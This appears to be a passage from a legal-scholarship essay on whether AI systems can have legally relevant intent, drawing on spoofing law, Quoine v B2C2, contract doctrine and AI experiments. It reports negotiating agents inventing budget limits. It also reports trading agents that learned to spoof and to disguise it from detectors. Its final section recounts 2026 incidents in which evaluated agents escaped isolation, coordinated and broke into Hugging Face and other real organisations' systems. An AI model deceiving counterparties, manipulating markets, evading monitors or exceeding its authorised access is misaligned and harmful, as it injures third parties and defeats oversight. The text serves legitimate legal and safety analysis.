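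An amendment from 2026 comes closer to what Ayres and Balkin recommend. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the legal text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not sell a system if generating such material is its intended purpose, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A business or other professional user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

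*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the lawmakers' reasons. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse and filtering its output, and they should match the state of the art. The ban on use does not cover people who generate the material by accident. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

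This amendment does not require anyone to investigate the system's own purpose. That works because the forbidden result is fairly easy to recognise, and a realistic sexual image made without consent is harmful whatever the system's purpose. Manipulation is harder to define by its results, since honest persuasion also changes what people do.

### Innocent conduct and harm that has not happened yet

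A rule that ignores purpose may cover too much. Suppose 3% of users on each of two platforms become seriously distressed. One platform shows war reports to people who follow the news, while the other has learned to frighten people because frightened people stay longer. A rule based only on effect would treat the platforms alike, whereas a rule based on purpose could distinguish them.

Defenders of objective standards can answer that a standard of reasonable care also distinguishes the two platforms. The test for defective products weighs a design's risks against its benefits. War reports inform the public, and the second platform could probably hold people's attention in less harmful ways. The European Commission similarly places lawful persuasion outside the ban on manipulation. It also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7%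 of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A standard of reasonable care works for many cases, but it requires a regulator to judge how valuable war reports are and how much distress they justify. A rule about purpose would leave that judgment to the platform and its users. The reasonable care standard helps even less with conduct that is wrong only because of its purpose, such as cutting prices to ruin a rival.

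Considering purpose also lets the law act before harm occurs. A man who plants a fake bomb supplied by undercover police has harmed nobody, but his intent is enough to justify stopping him. A rule based on effects needs evidence of an effect, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the harm from manipulation can build up without any single event serious enough to prove it. The adopted Article 5 still has this problem, because even a company that sets out to distort people's behaviour does not break the ban unless significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely.

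The defenders reply that likely harm is enough. Under the European Commission's guidelines, regulators can act before anyone is harmed, relying on scientific knowledge and information about how the system affects people, and they should ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Ayres and Balkin propose duties to test and filter that would also apply before the first complaint.

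For a new system, though, a regulator may have little information about harm, and that information may be misleading. If a recommender frightens people because only frightened people keep watching, it may find new ways to frighten them after engineers block the worst videos. Past figures would then understate the risk. A defender of objective standards can accept this and still keep intent out of the legal rule. Investigators could study what the recommender aims at to predict the harm it will cause, and the court would decide only whether the company took reasonable care to prevent that harm.

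## The view that intent is something the law assigns

Gervais and Nay agree with Ayres and Balkin that courts need not find that a machine has a mind, but would keep intent in the law. They argue that courts and legislatures have always used intent not only to describe a person's state of mind but also to decide when a promise becomes binding, how much blame someone deserves and which conduct calls for stricter duties. On their view, a judge may treat a chatbot's conduct as intentional where that serves the rule's purpose, whether or not the chatbot actually intends anything.

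### Contracts, electronic agents and companies

Contract law provides the clearest precedent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious.

The same approach works for software. Two US laws, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act, recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", programs that can conclude a deal without anyone reviewing it. According to Gervais and Nay, a firm's decision to use such a program supplies the necessary intent. A firm that instructs a program to negotiate the best available terms accepts the risk of unexpected terms, as it would with a human negotiator.

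Companies have no minds, but US courts have convicted them of crimes since at least 1909 by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's. Some courts also add together what different employees know. Suppose one employee of a toy company knows that the paint on its toys contains lead, and another knows that children chew the toys. A court could find that the company knew it was exposing children to lead, although no single person knew this.

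These precedents show that the law sometimes assigns a state of mind that nobody had, but not that legal intent is never a fact about a mind. English juries in murder cases like *Woollin* must decide what the defendant actually foresaw. Gervais and Nay point out that courts usually infer intent from conduct, but this means only that conduct is evidence of intent. The intent can still be a fact about the defendant's mind, just as an infection that a doctor infers from a fever is a fact about the patient.

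### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay separate legal questions into three layers. Status concerns who is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns whose intent and responsibility the law recognises. Governance concerns how liability rules, regulation and insurance manage risk and compensate victims. A court could treat a chatbot's deception as intentional and attribute it to the company that runs the chatbot, without giving the chatbot any rights.

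One might object that this effectively makes the chatbot a legal person. The proponents reply that personhood has consequences throughout the law, whereas a court can attribute intent for one rule at a time. Conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial. They oppose attributing criminal intent to AI systems at all, and they leave responsibility with people and companies.

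They propose five factors that strengthen the case for treating a system's conduct as intentional:

- It chooses its own methods, so there is a wide gap between what people told it to do and what it did.
- It keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles.
- Its design leads people to trust it or become attached to it.
- Nobody, including its designers, can adequately explain its behaviour.
- It operates in a high-risk field, such as healthcare, or deals with vulnerable people, such as children.

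Autonomy and persistence are evidence of purpose, but the other factors mostly are not. If opacity counted as evidence, the case for intent would weaken once engineers worked out how a recommender chose its videos, even if they discovered that it was frightening people to keep them watching. Installing a chatbot in a hospital raises the risk but does not make the chatbot more purposeful. Opacity and risk are better reasons to demand explanations and greater care from the company. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a defendant that cannot explain its system, and a court could do this without calling the system's conduct intentional.

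### Experiments on persistence and negotiation

Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents behave in ways that courts associate with intent. They first asked an agent to build a web server with a login system. Across 50 trials, they obstructed the agent with missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings, varying the order and severity at random.

The agent rarely just repeated a failed command. It tried other methods and sometimes switched to another programming language. In some trials it gave up, but it never replaced the task with a different one. In some of the trials that counted as giving up, it still wrote complete code, but the faults prevented the code from running. Surprisingly, the agent completed the task most often when all four kinds of fault were present. The researchers suggest that small repairs were useless in that case, so the agent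 had to start again with a new design.

This is good evidence that the agent could keep to a goal. But a person gave it that goal, so the experiment does not show that the agent had a purpose of its own. The finding about severe faults is also hard to assess because the researchers do not report the completion rates and each level of severity covers only some of the 50 trials.

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's instructions were to minimise cost, keep its options open and get access to the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a template or advice on tactics. They reached agreement every time, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and included terms their instructions had not mentioned. They also bluffed by inventing budget limits and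 cost constraints.

The bluffing is more relevant to machine intent, because nobody had asked the agents to mislead each other. Gervais and Nay note that the law generally holds people responsible for misrepresentations their agents make within the scope of their authority. But the negotiating agents may have mentioned budget limits only because human negotiators often do. Researchers could check this by fixing the price in advance and leaving only the other terms open. If the buyer stopped inventing limits, that would suggest it had invented them to lower the price.

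The perfect rate of agreement is also ambiguous. The agents might always have reached a deal because they pursued their objectives skilfully or because they were too willing to agree. Including negotiations in which no deal could satisfy both sides' instructions would help, since it would show whether the agents walked away.

Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested only some aspects of autonomy, in controlled settings, and that the results do not apply to every AI system or establish consciousness or moral agency. They do not name the model they tested. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction. They present this as another example of autonomy, but it is also a reason for other researchers to repeat the work.

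### Using the system as evidence about people

In *Operational Agency*, Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang instead propose examining an AI system's features to learn about the people who made and used it. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction because courts would look through the system to human choices. Corporate personhood, by contrast, can shield the people behind a company.

Their approach uses the system's goals as evidence of human intent, its predictions as evidence of what people could foresee, and its safety features as evidence of how much care they took. For example, a reward function written to get around copyright protections would be direct evidence that the developers intended infringement. An instruction to maximise engagement whatever the consequences might instead point to recklessness or negligence. If the system had logged a prediction that a way of talking to users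 would probably distress them, the developer could hardly claim that the distress was unforeseeable.

Mukherjee and Chang's argument about foresight, which compares the developer to a drug company whose clinical data predicted a side effect, is persuasive. Their argument about intent works less well for learned systems. They describe a system's goals as the "encoded, operational will of its human creators", but the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level although its designers had rewarded it for getting the coin. Anyone who inferred the designers' purpose from the agent's behaviour would have been wrong. Reading the reward function would have shown what the designers wanted, but not what the agent had learned to do.

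They also rely on the practice of adding together what a company's employees know. In the toy company, however, somebody knew each of the relevant facts. When a system learns a harmful tactic in training, perhaps nobody knows any part of it.

### A trade at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what a company knew about trades its software had made overnight. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market-maker, constantly placing orders to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with.

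On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. That program then stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the existing orders ran out. The platform's software wrongly flagged two traders who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

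The best price came from a trading firm called B2C2. Its software normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written most of the software, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so it could keep running when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market price, for about 3,092 bitcoin.

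Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's user agreement that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine replied that the trades were invalid because the borrowers had made a mistake.

Under Singapore law, one party's mistake about a term makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also acted unconscionably. Quoine's defence therefore depended on what B2C2 knew, but nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened. The academics Low and Mik pointed out that if this were enough to defeat the defence, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the doctrine.

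The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always give the same response to the same input, so the judges reasoned that the relevant knowledge belonged to the person who had chosen the responses. The trial judge had considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the code. The Singapore Court of Appeal extended the period to the moment of each contract, so that a trader who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to exploit it cannot escape the doctrine.

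The judges then asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and meant to take advantage of that mistake. They found that he had not. He had lowered the price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. His main aims were to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he thought trades at that price were unlikely. The majority also held that the borrowers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its agreement with B2C2.

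Lord Mance dissented. He agreed that the mistake did not concern a term, but he would have set the trades aside under the more flexible rules of equity. He thought the court should ask whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave this email little weight because it came after the trades, but Lord Mance thought it made the answer obvious.

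He also argued that the majority's test is almost impossible to meet, because Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown or believe in advance that nobody could ever have a sensible reason to trade at 10 bitcoin. The majority answered that it would be artificial to imagine a human checking the trades, since the parties had chosen a method with no final human check.

The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, which matters because what they buy may soon pass to others. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. But nobody argued that these sales should prevent the court from setting the trades aside, and Lord Mance's approach would have avoided an enormous windfall. His test is also a purer example of the law assigning knowledge, because it would have attributed to B2C2 what a person would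 have known if one had been watching, whereas the majority attributed to it what Boonen actually knew.

### If the software had learned its price

The law firm Kingsley Napley says the case might have been much harder if B2C2's software had chosen its own price limits. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the same difficulty by asking whose mental state matters when such a system makes the contract. The trial judge also expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

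Suppose B2C2 had trained its software in a simulated market, and the software had learned that orders at 10 bitcoin sometimes succeed when other traders' systems fail. It therefore places such orders whenever the market is nearly empty, and nobody at B2C2 notices. Under the majority's rule, the trades would probably stand, because no human knew of the tactic, and even if the programmers should have discovered it, it would be hard to show that they had acted unconscionably. Yet if Boonen had written the same tactic himself to exploit mistakes, B2C2 could have lost the money. Cheong and Zou's proposal to adapt the doctrine of unconscionability to automated contracts might reduce this gap, and Lord Mance's test would treat the two cases alike.

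The majority's reasoning depends on whether somebody chose or understood a program's response, so determinism is not the right dividing line. A trained program that has stopped learning may always give the same response to the same input, although no programmer chose that response. A simple program that adds a small random amount to a fixed price is not deterministic, but its programmer would understand exactly what it does.

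Kingsley Napley quotes the British judge Lord Briggs, who noted in 2018 that courts already know how to identify the "governing mind of a corporation". That experience helps when a director knows what the software is doing. Examining the software would be more useful for a tactic that nobody knows about. Engineers could run it in a simulated market where other traders' systems never fail, and retrain it there if necessary. If it stopped placing orders at 10 bitcoin, that would suggest it had been placing them to exploit such failures. A court would then have a factual basis for attributing that purpose to B2C2.

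### The UN model law

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a template for national laws from the United Nations body for international trade law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It does not matter what that person was thinking, and an unexpected result is not enough to prevent attribution. The accompanying guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own.

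The drafters considered adding a rule on states of mind. One suggestion was that a person's state of mind could be inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. They left the rule out because national laws and individual cases vary too much, and left judges to identify the relevant factors. The template therefore has a rule for deciding whose action it was, but none for deciding what that person intended or knew.

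An optional article prevents one party from relying on an automated action if the other party could not reasonably have expected it, and if the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. Applied to *Quoine*, the article might protect the borrowers, who could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But a court would still have to decide what B2C2 should have known while nobody there was watching, the question that divided the judges.

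Businesses can also settle such questions in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms that the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

### What keeps the assignment from being arbitrary

Gervais and Nay argue that courts must justify each assignment of intent by the function of the rule they are applying. This limits courts' freedom to assign intent to any defendant they want to rule against, because the function also determines which facts matter.

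The rule in *Lucy v. Zehmer* protects people who reasonably rely on a promise, so the court looked at what the buyer could see and hear. If the buyer had known that the seller was joking, he would have had no reliance to protect. A rule against exploiting mistakes depends on different facts, such as why a trader or its software offered a particular price. A rule for assigning intent can also defeat the purpose of the law it belongs to, as the abandoned rule in *DPP v Smith* did by blurring the line between murder and manslaughter.

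A rule might forbid platforms from distressing users in order to hold their attention. Some recommenders might hold attention by upsetting users, while others do so with fast, loud videos that upset users only as a by-product. If a court assigned the forbidden purpose to both kinds, it would turn the rule into a general ban on causing distress. A legislature might want such a ban, but it could write one without mentioning intent.

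The five factors may not distinguish these recommenders. Both could be equally autonomous, persistent and opaque, and serve the same users in ways that inspire the same trust. To tell them apart, a court would need to apply the persistence factor to the distress itself. For example, engineers could block the most upsetting videos and see whether each recommender then upset people in new ways or just showed other fast, loud videos.

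## Conduct that is wrong only because of its purpose

A rule against distressing users in order to hold their attention makes purpose part of the wrong. Many existing laws do the same. They create purpose-defined offences, which Ashton calls "why-crimes", where conduct is lawful unless someone does it for a forbidden purpose. If machines have no purposes, or if nobody can find out what those purposes are, we cannot tell whether a machine has done what these laws forbid, let alone who should answer for it.

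Many of these laws concern trade. Ashton cites the legal scholar Peter Cane, who explains that some economic wrongs require more than recklessness because a lower standard would also stop acceptable business practices.

### Orders that a trader means to cancel

Spoofing is the clearest example. On an electronic exchange, traders post bids (orders to buy) and offers (orders to sell), which they can usually cancel until someone accepts them. Other traders watch these orders for signs of where the price is heading. A spoofer posts orders he does not want anyone to accept, to mislead the traders who are watching.

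In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the US appeals judge Kenneth Ripple describes a trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 a bushel when the price is $3.05. He places large orders to sell at $3.04, then at $3.03 and so on. This makes the market seem to have too much corn, so the price falls. Once he has bought at $3.00, he cancels the large orders within milliseconds. He can then do the same in reverse to sell at a higher price.

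In 2010 the US Congress banned spoofing on futures markets, defining it as posting an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Without that intent, placing an order and then cancelling it is lawful.

In *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, explained how it interprets the ban. Recklessness does not violate it, nor does cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. But the CFTC refused to require an intention to manipulate the market. The question is therefore only whether the trader, when placing the order, intended to cancel it before anyone accepted it.

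### Proving intent from a program's design

Michael Coscia's case shows how a court can answer that question when a person has commissioned the software. In 2011 Coscia had two trading programs built. In one copper trade, they posted an order to sell five contracts above the market price and large orders to buy at rising prices. After the five contracts sold, the programs offered 184 contracts at falling prices and bought five back for less. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

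The programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had wanted them to act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually measured in milliseconds), as soon as anyone accepted part of them, or once the small order had gone through. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders accepted 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones.

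Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. Judge Ripple replied that lawful traders cancel because of something that happens after they place the order, whereas Coscia never meant his large orders to be filled. The court upheld his conviction and his three-year prison sentence.

Coscia's programs also cancelled orders only under certain conditions, but those conditions left a large order almost no chance of being completely filled. If nobody accepted it, it expired almost at once, and if somebody began to accept it, the program withdrew the rest. An honest trader might also withdraw the rest of an order, for example because the other side seems to know something. Ripple accepts that no single piece of evidence necessarily proves spoofing, and relies on the evidence in combination.

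The same court considered spoofing again in August 2025, in *United States v. Smith*. Three former JPMorgan traders argued that their spoof orders were not fraudulent because they did not misrepresent an essential element of the bargain. The court rejected this argument and held that spoofing is fraud, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

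### Testing a system that taught itself to trade

In Coscia's case, the programmer could tell the jury what his client had asked for. Suppose instead that a firm trains a system to make as much money as it can within certain risk limits, and the system ends up cancelling almost all of its orders. Ashton uses this example to ask how anyone could tell whether the system is spoofing.

The cancellation rate does not show whether a system is posting decoy orders. A market maker earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices and has to replace its orders whenever the market moves, so it may cancel nearly all of them even though it wants to trade. And a system that cancels no more often than average might still post decoys whenever it has something to sell.

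Under Ashton's counterfactual test, the system aims to cancel its orders if it would not post them without the ability to cancel them.

Suppose a spoofer posts 1,000 decoys. Each decoy adds $20 to the spoofer's profit on a small trade, but costs the spoofer $200 if someone accepts it. The spoofer cancels 995 before anyone accepts them. A market maker also posts 1,000 orders. Other traders accept 20 of them at an up-to-date price, which earns the market maker $1 each. They accept another five just after the price has moved, which costs it $2 each, and it cancels the other 975. Suppose also that, if neither could cancel, other traders would accept 500 of the decoys, and 500 more of the market maker's orders at out-of-date prices.

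| For every 1,000 orders | Market maker | Spoofer |
|---|---|---|
| Orders cancelled | 975 | 995 |
| Total profit | $10 | $19,000 |
| Total profit if it could not cancel | −$990 | −$80,000 |
| Average gain when someone accepts an order | $0.40 | −$200 |

A spoofer and a market maker would both lose money if they could not cancel their orders, so both would stop posting them. A test that infers intent from this implies that both aim to cancel, which is wrong about the market maker. The market maker wants to be able to cancel if the price moves, but that is not why it posts the order. Similarly, a driver who would refuse to set out without brakes is not driving in order to brake.

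We could repair the test by blocking cancellations only while an order's price is up to date. The market maker would keep placing orders, since it earns $1 whenever someone accepts one at an up-to-date price, but the spoofer would still stop, because it loses $200 whenever someone accepts a decoy.

A simpler test is whether the system would be worse off if someone accepted its order. Ashton similarly suggests that a system intends to cancel if it is disappointed when a trade prevents it from cancelling. In the example, the market maker gains $0.40 on average when someone accepts an order and the spoofer loses $200, so the test distinguishes them. Investigators have to use the average outcome foreseeable when the system placed the order, because in hindsight the market maker was also worse off on the five orders it failed to cancel in time.

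This test can also go wrong. A trade association told the CFTC that traders sometimes order more than they need to be sure of getting enough, then cancel the rest. These traders would be worse off if someone accepted the surplus, but they do want to trade. Investigators would therefore have to consider the whole order, not just the cancelled part.

The test could also miss some manipulation. A firm might post a huge order mainly to push up the price, but be content to own the shares if someone accepts. To detect this, investigators could simulate a market in which other traders can accept the order but do not otherwise react to it. If the system stops posting such orders in the simulation, it was probably posting them to influence other traders. However, this is only evidence of an intention to manipulate, and the statute instead requires an intention to cancel.

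### A trading agent that discovered spoofing

The computer scientist David Byrd showed in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) that a system can learn to spoof when its only objective is profit. Byrd built a simulated market in which the system traded alongside 1,010 other traders. Ten of them were high-frequency traders that predicted short-term price changes from the displayed orders, so a spoofer could mislead them.

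Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its behaviour to train a detector. The detector examines 20 consecutive actions, such as placing or cancelling a buy order, and gives them a score between 0 and 1 for how much they look like spoofing.

Byrd then replaced the handwritten program with a reinforcement-learning agent. One version could only buy, sell or do nothing. It made a modest profit, and its detector score was close to zero. Another version could also post orders to buy slightly below the market price and cancel them later. It earned far more, mostly at the expense of the traders that watched the orders, and its average detector score was 0.755.

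The second version also had rare but catastrophic losses. Byrd suggests that these happened when other traders accepted its decoy orders. If so, the agent was much worse off when those orders were filled, as we would expect of a spoofer.

Byrd tried two ways to steer the agent away from spoofing. One reduces the reward for a profitable sale in proportion to the detector's score, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.8 counts as $20. The other makes the agent less likely to choose an action that would raise the score.

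| Agent | Detector score | Average daily profit | Average daily result for traders watching the orders (except the fastest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Adjusted choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The two methods cut the agent's profit by about two-thirds. Byrd concludes that the agent remained profitable without learning to spoof, but acknowledges that the experiment treats a high detector score as spoofing. The detector recognises patterns of orders, so penalising a high score discourages those patterns, whether or not the agent stops misleading anyone.

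The results give some grounds for suspecting that the steered agents were still misleading other traders. These agents still earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not cancel, and the traders watching the orders still lost nearly 50 times as much. But the catastrophic losses disappeared, which suggests that the steered agents took fewer risks with orders they did not want anyone to accept. Byrd could investigate further by making the ten high-frequency traders ignore a steered agent's orders. If the agent's profits then collapsed, it had probably still been misleading them.

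Evasion is a realistic concern. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another simulation in which a model learned to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making.

Byrd also points out that a firm whose agent learns to spoof by accident may not be breaking the law, because the CFTC excludes recklessness.

### Manipulation without cancelled orders

More recent experiments concern pump-and-dump schemes, in which a trader pushes up the price of something it owns and then sells. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a trading agent choose a number between −1 and 1 along with each trade. A language model turned the number into a social media post that was gloomy or enthusiastic about the stock. Another trader read these posts and bought or sold according to their tone.

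The agent's only objective was to maximise its reward, and it had no information about what its choices meant. Its average daily profit was about $803 when it could post, compared with about $533 when it could not. However, profits varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of more than $1,300 for seven of the nine stocks, so chance may explain some of the increase.

Even if the whole increase is real, the agent could hardly have intended to deceive anyone with words, because it did not know that its number became a post. But it may have intended to make the other trader buy. To check, researchers could fix the other trader's orders in advance and see whether the agent still slants its posts.

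*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a scheme that needs neither cancelled orders nor false statements. In the paper's simulated market, a 20-share trade has only about 1.35 times as much lasting effect on the price as a one-share trade. Buying 20 shares one at a time therefore pushes the price up about 15 times as far as selling all 20 at once pushes it down. If trading costs are low enough, a trader can profit purely from its own effect on the price.

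After 500 practice sessions, the trading agent bought for 20 steps and sold everything at the last one. This was profitable when prices were moderately volatile but not when they were highly volatile. Every trade was genuine, so an observer could object only to the reason for it.

It is less clear that the agent bought in order to raise the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that the reward for each step was highest when the agent bought, and that the agent sold first if they reversed a sign in the reward formula. It might have bought only for the immediate reward. They could test this by training the agent with the same reward in a market where its trades do not move the price. If it still bought for 20 steps, raising the price was probably not its aim.

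### Predatory pricing and discriminatory purpose

Predatory pricing raises the same problem outside financial markets. In 2005, Australia's competition regulator described it as pricing intended to eliminate or seriously damage a competitor, keep one out of the market, or deter competition.

Suppose a pricing algorithm sets a price of $6 for goods that cost the seller $8, and the seller loses $40,000 before its only rival closes. The algorithm then raises the price, and the seller earns an extra $100,000. Investigators could retrain the algorithm in a simulation where the rival always has enough money to stay open. If it no longer prices below cost, it was probably doing so to drive the rival out. If it still does, it may have had another reason, such as clearing old stock.

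Some discrimination claims also depend on purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that people who challenge a law as unconstitutional racial discrimination must show that it has a discriminatory purpose. Showing that the law affects one race more than another is not enough on its own.

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee argues that opaque AI systems could block such claims. Ashton explains that Bathaee distinguishes "basis intent", where the reason for an action is part of the offence, from "gatekeeper intent", which a claimant has to show before a claim can go ahead. If an AI system made the decision and nobody can show why, the claim may not be able to go ahead, however great the harm.

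Experiments would solve only part of this problem. Suppose a city uses a learned system to choose which homes to inspect, and the system relies heavily on postcodes. Engineers could retrain it on data in which postcodes still predict safety violations but no longer reveal anything about race. If it still relies on postcodes, race was probably not the reason. But even if its choices depended on race, a court might hold that the constitutional rule concerns officials' purposes, not their software's. The claimant would then need evidence that officials knew about the pattern and chose the system because of it.

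### Rewriting the rules around effects

People who want the law to judge machines by objective standards can reply that these rules should stop referring to purpose. The US statute that bans spoofing already contains a rule that doesn't refer to it. The rule forbids traders from "violating bids or offers", for example by buying at more than the lowest available price. *Deterring Disruption* (2013) interprets this as strict liability, and the CFTC requires no intent to disrupt the market. The rule works because the forbidden conduct is easy to describe without mentioning anyone's reasons.

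Another part of the statute covers disorderly trading in the closing period, when the exchange sets an official price. Recklessness is enough to break this rule, but the CFTC does not treat a large effect on the official price as a violation by itself.

A similar rule for spoofing might require traders to leave every large order open for more than a second. Evidence at Coscia's trial showed that only 0.57% of his large orders lasted that long, so almost all of them would have broken the rule, but so would about 35% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

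Such a rule would also make trading more expensive. In the earlier example, a market maker that could never cancel would lose $990 on 1,000 orders, of which other traders would accept 525. To break even, it would need to earn about $1.89 more on each accepted order. If each order were for 100 shares, the people trading with it would have to pay nearly two cents more a share. A one-second delay would cost less, but people who had done nothing wrong would still pay for it.

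If lawmakers instead penalised orders that move the price, the rule would cover a pension fund that buys a large number of shares for its members, but not a decoy order that fools nobody. The present law can cover the failed decoy, because prosecutors do not have to show that a spoofer actually manipulated the market.

The drawbacks of ignoring purpose vary from rule to rule. A ban on selling below cost would be easy to enforce against an algorithm but would also stop clearance sales and introductory offers. A discrimination rule based on effects would let people challenge the opaque systems that worry Bathaee. It would also force governments to justify many ordinary taxes and licensing rules that affect some groups more than others. A legislature might accept that burden for decisions about jobs or housing but not for all decisions.

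Byrd proposes that regulators encourage or require firms to train their trading systems with detectors of unwanted behaviour. The rule could leave out purpose, and a firm could comply without asking what its system intended, but building the detector would still require a way to identify purpose. Byrd could train his spoofing detector only because he knew which orders came from a program he had written to spoof. In a real market, someone would first have to decide which past orders were spoofing, and choosing those with high cancellation rates would teach the detector to flag market makers.

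## When a system acts on a purpose that no person had

Byrd's trading agent learned to spoof in a simulated market. In 2026, AI models under test broke into real organisations' computers, although nobody at the companies testing them had wanted this. OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of what their models were supposed to do and what they did. We can use these accounts to ask what the models intended and whether the answer changes the legal position of the people behind them.

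### The 2026 break-ins

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. In each task, an agent (one running copy of a model) must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI ran this test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. They entered parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

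OpenAI let three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in a search of its own records. Its models had been doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, which involved breaking into a fictional organisation's computers to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

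| Models | What the company had told them | What they entered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Use only the specified flaw, because other methods will fail | OpenAI's research systems, Hugging Face and a few accounts on other services |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | This is a simulation without internet access | A real company that shared a name with the fictional target |
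| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | A security company whose scanner had installed a malicious package that the model published |
| Anthropic's internal research model | The same | An unrelated company's application |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No internet access | Systems belonging to third parties |

In other cases, the model had not been misinformed about its surroundings or had not been told to attack anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately let it access. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that one agent had been researching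 public spending on medicines.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Entering a system to get something that a task requires looks like means-end intent. OpenAI's figures support this reading. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. So the agents that looked for help elsewhere were mostly those that could not succeed in the permitted way. Alternatively, agents with these tasks may have worked longer and had more time to find the board.

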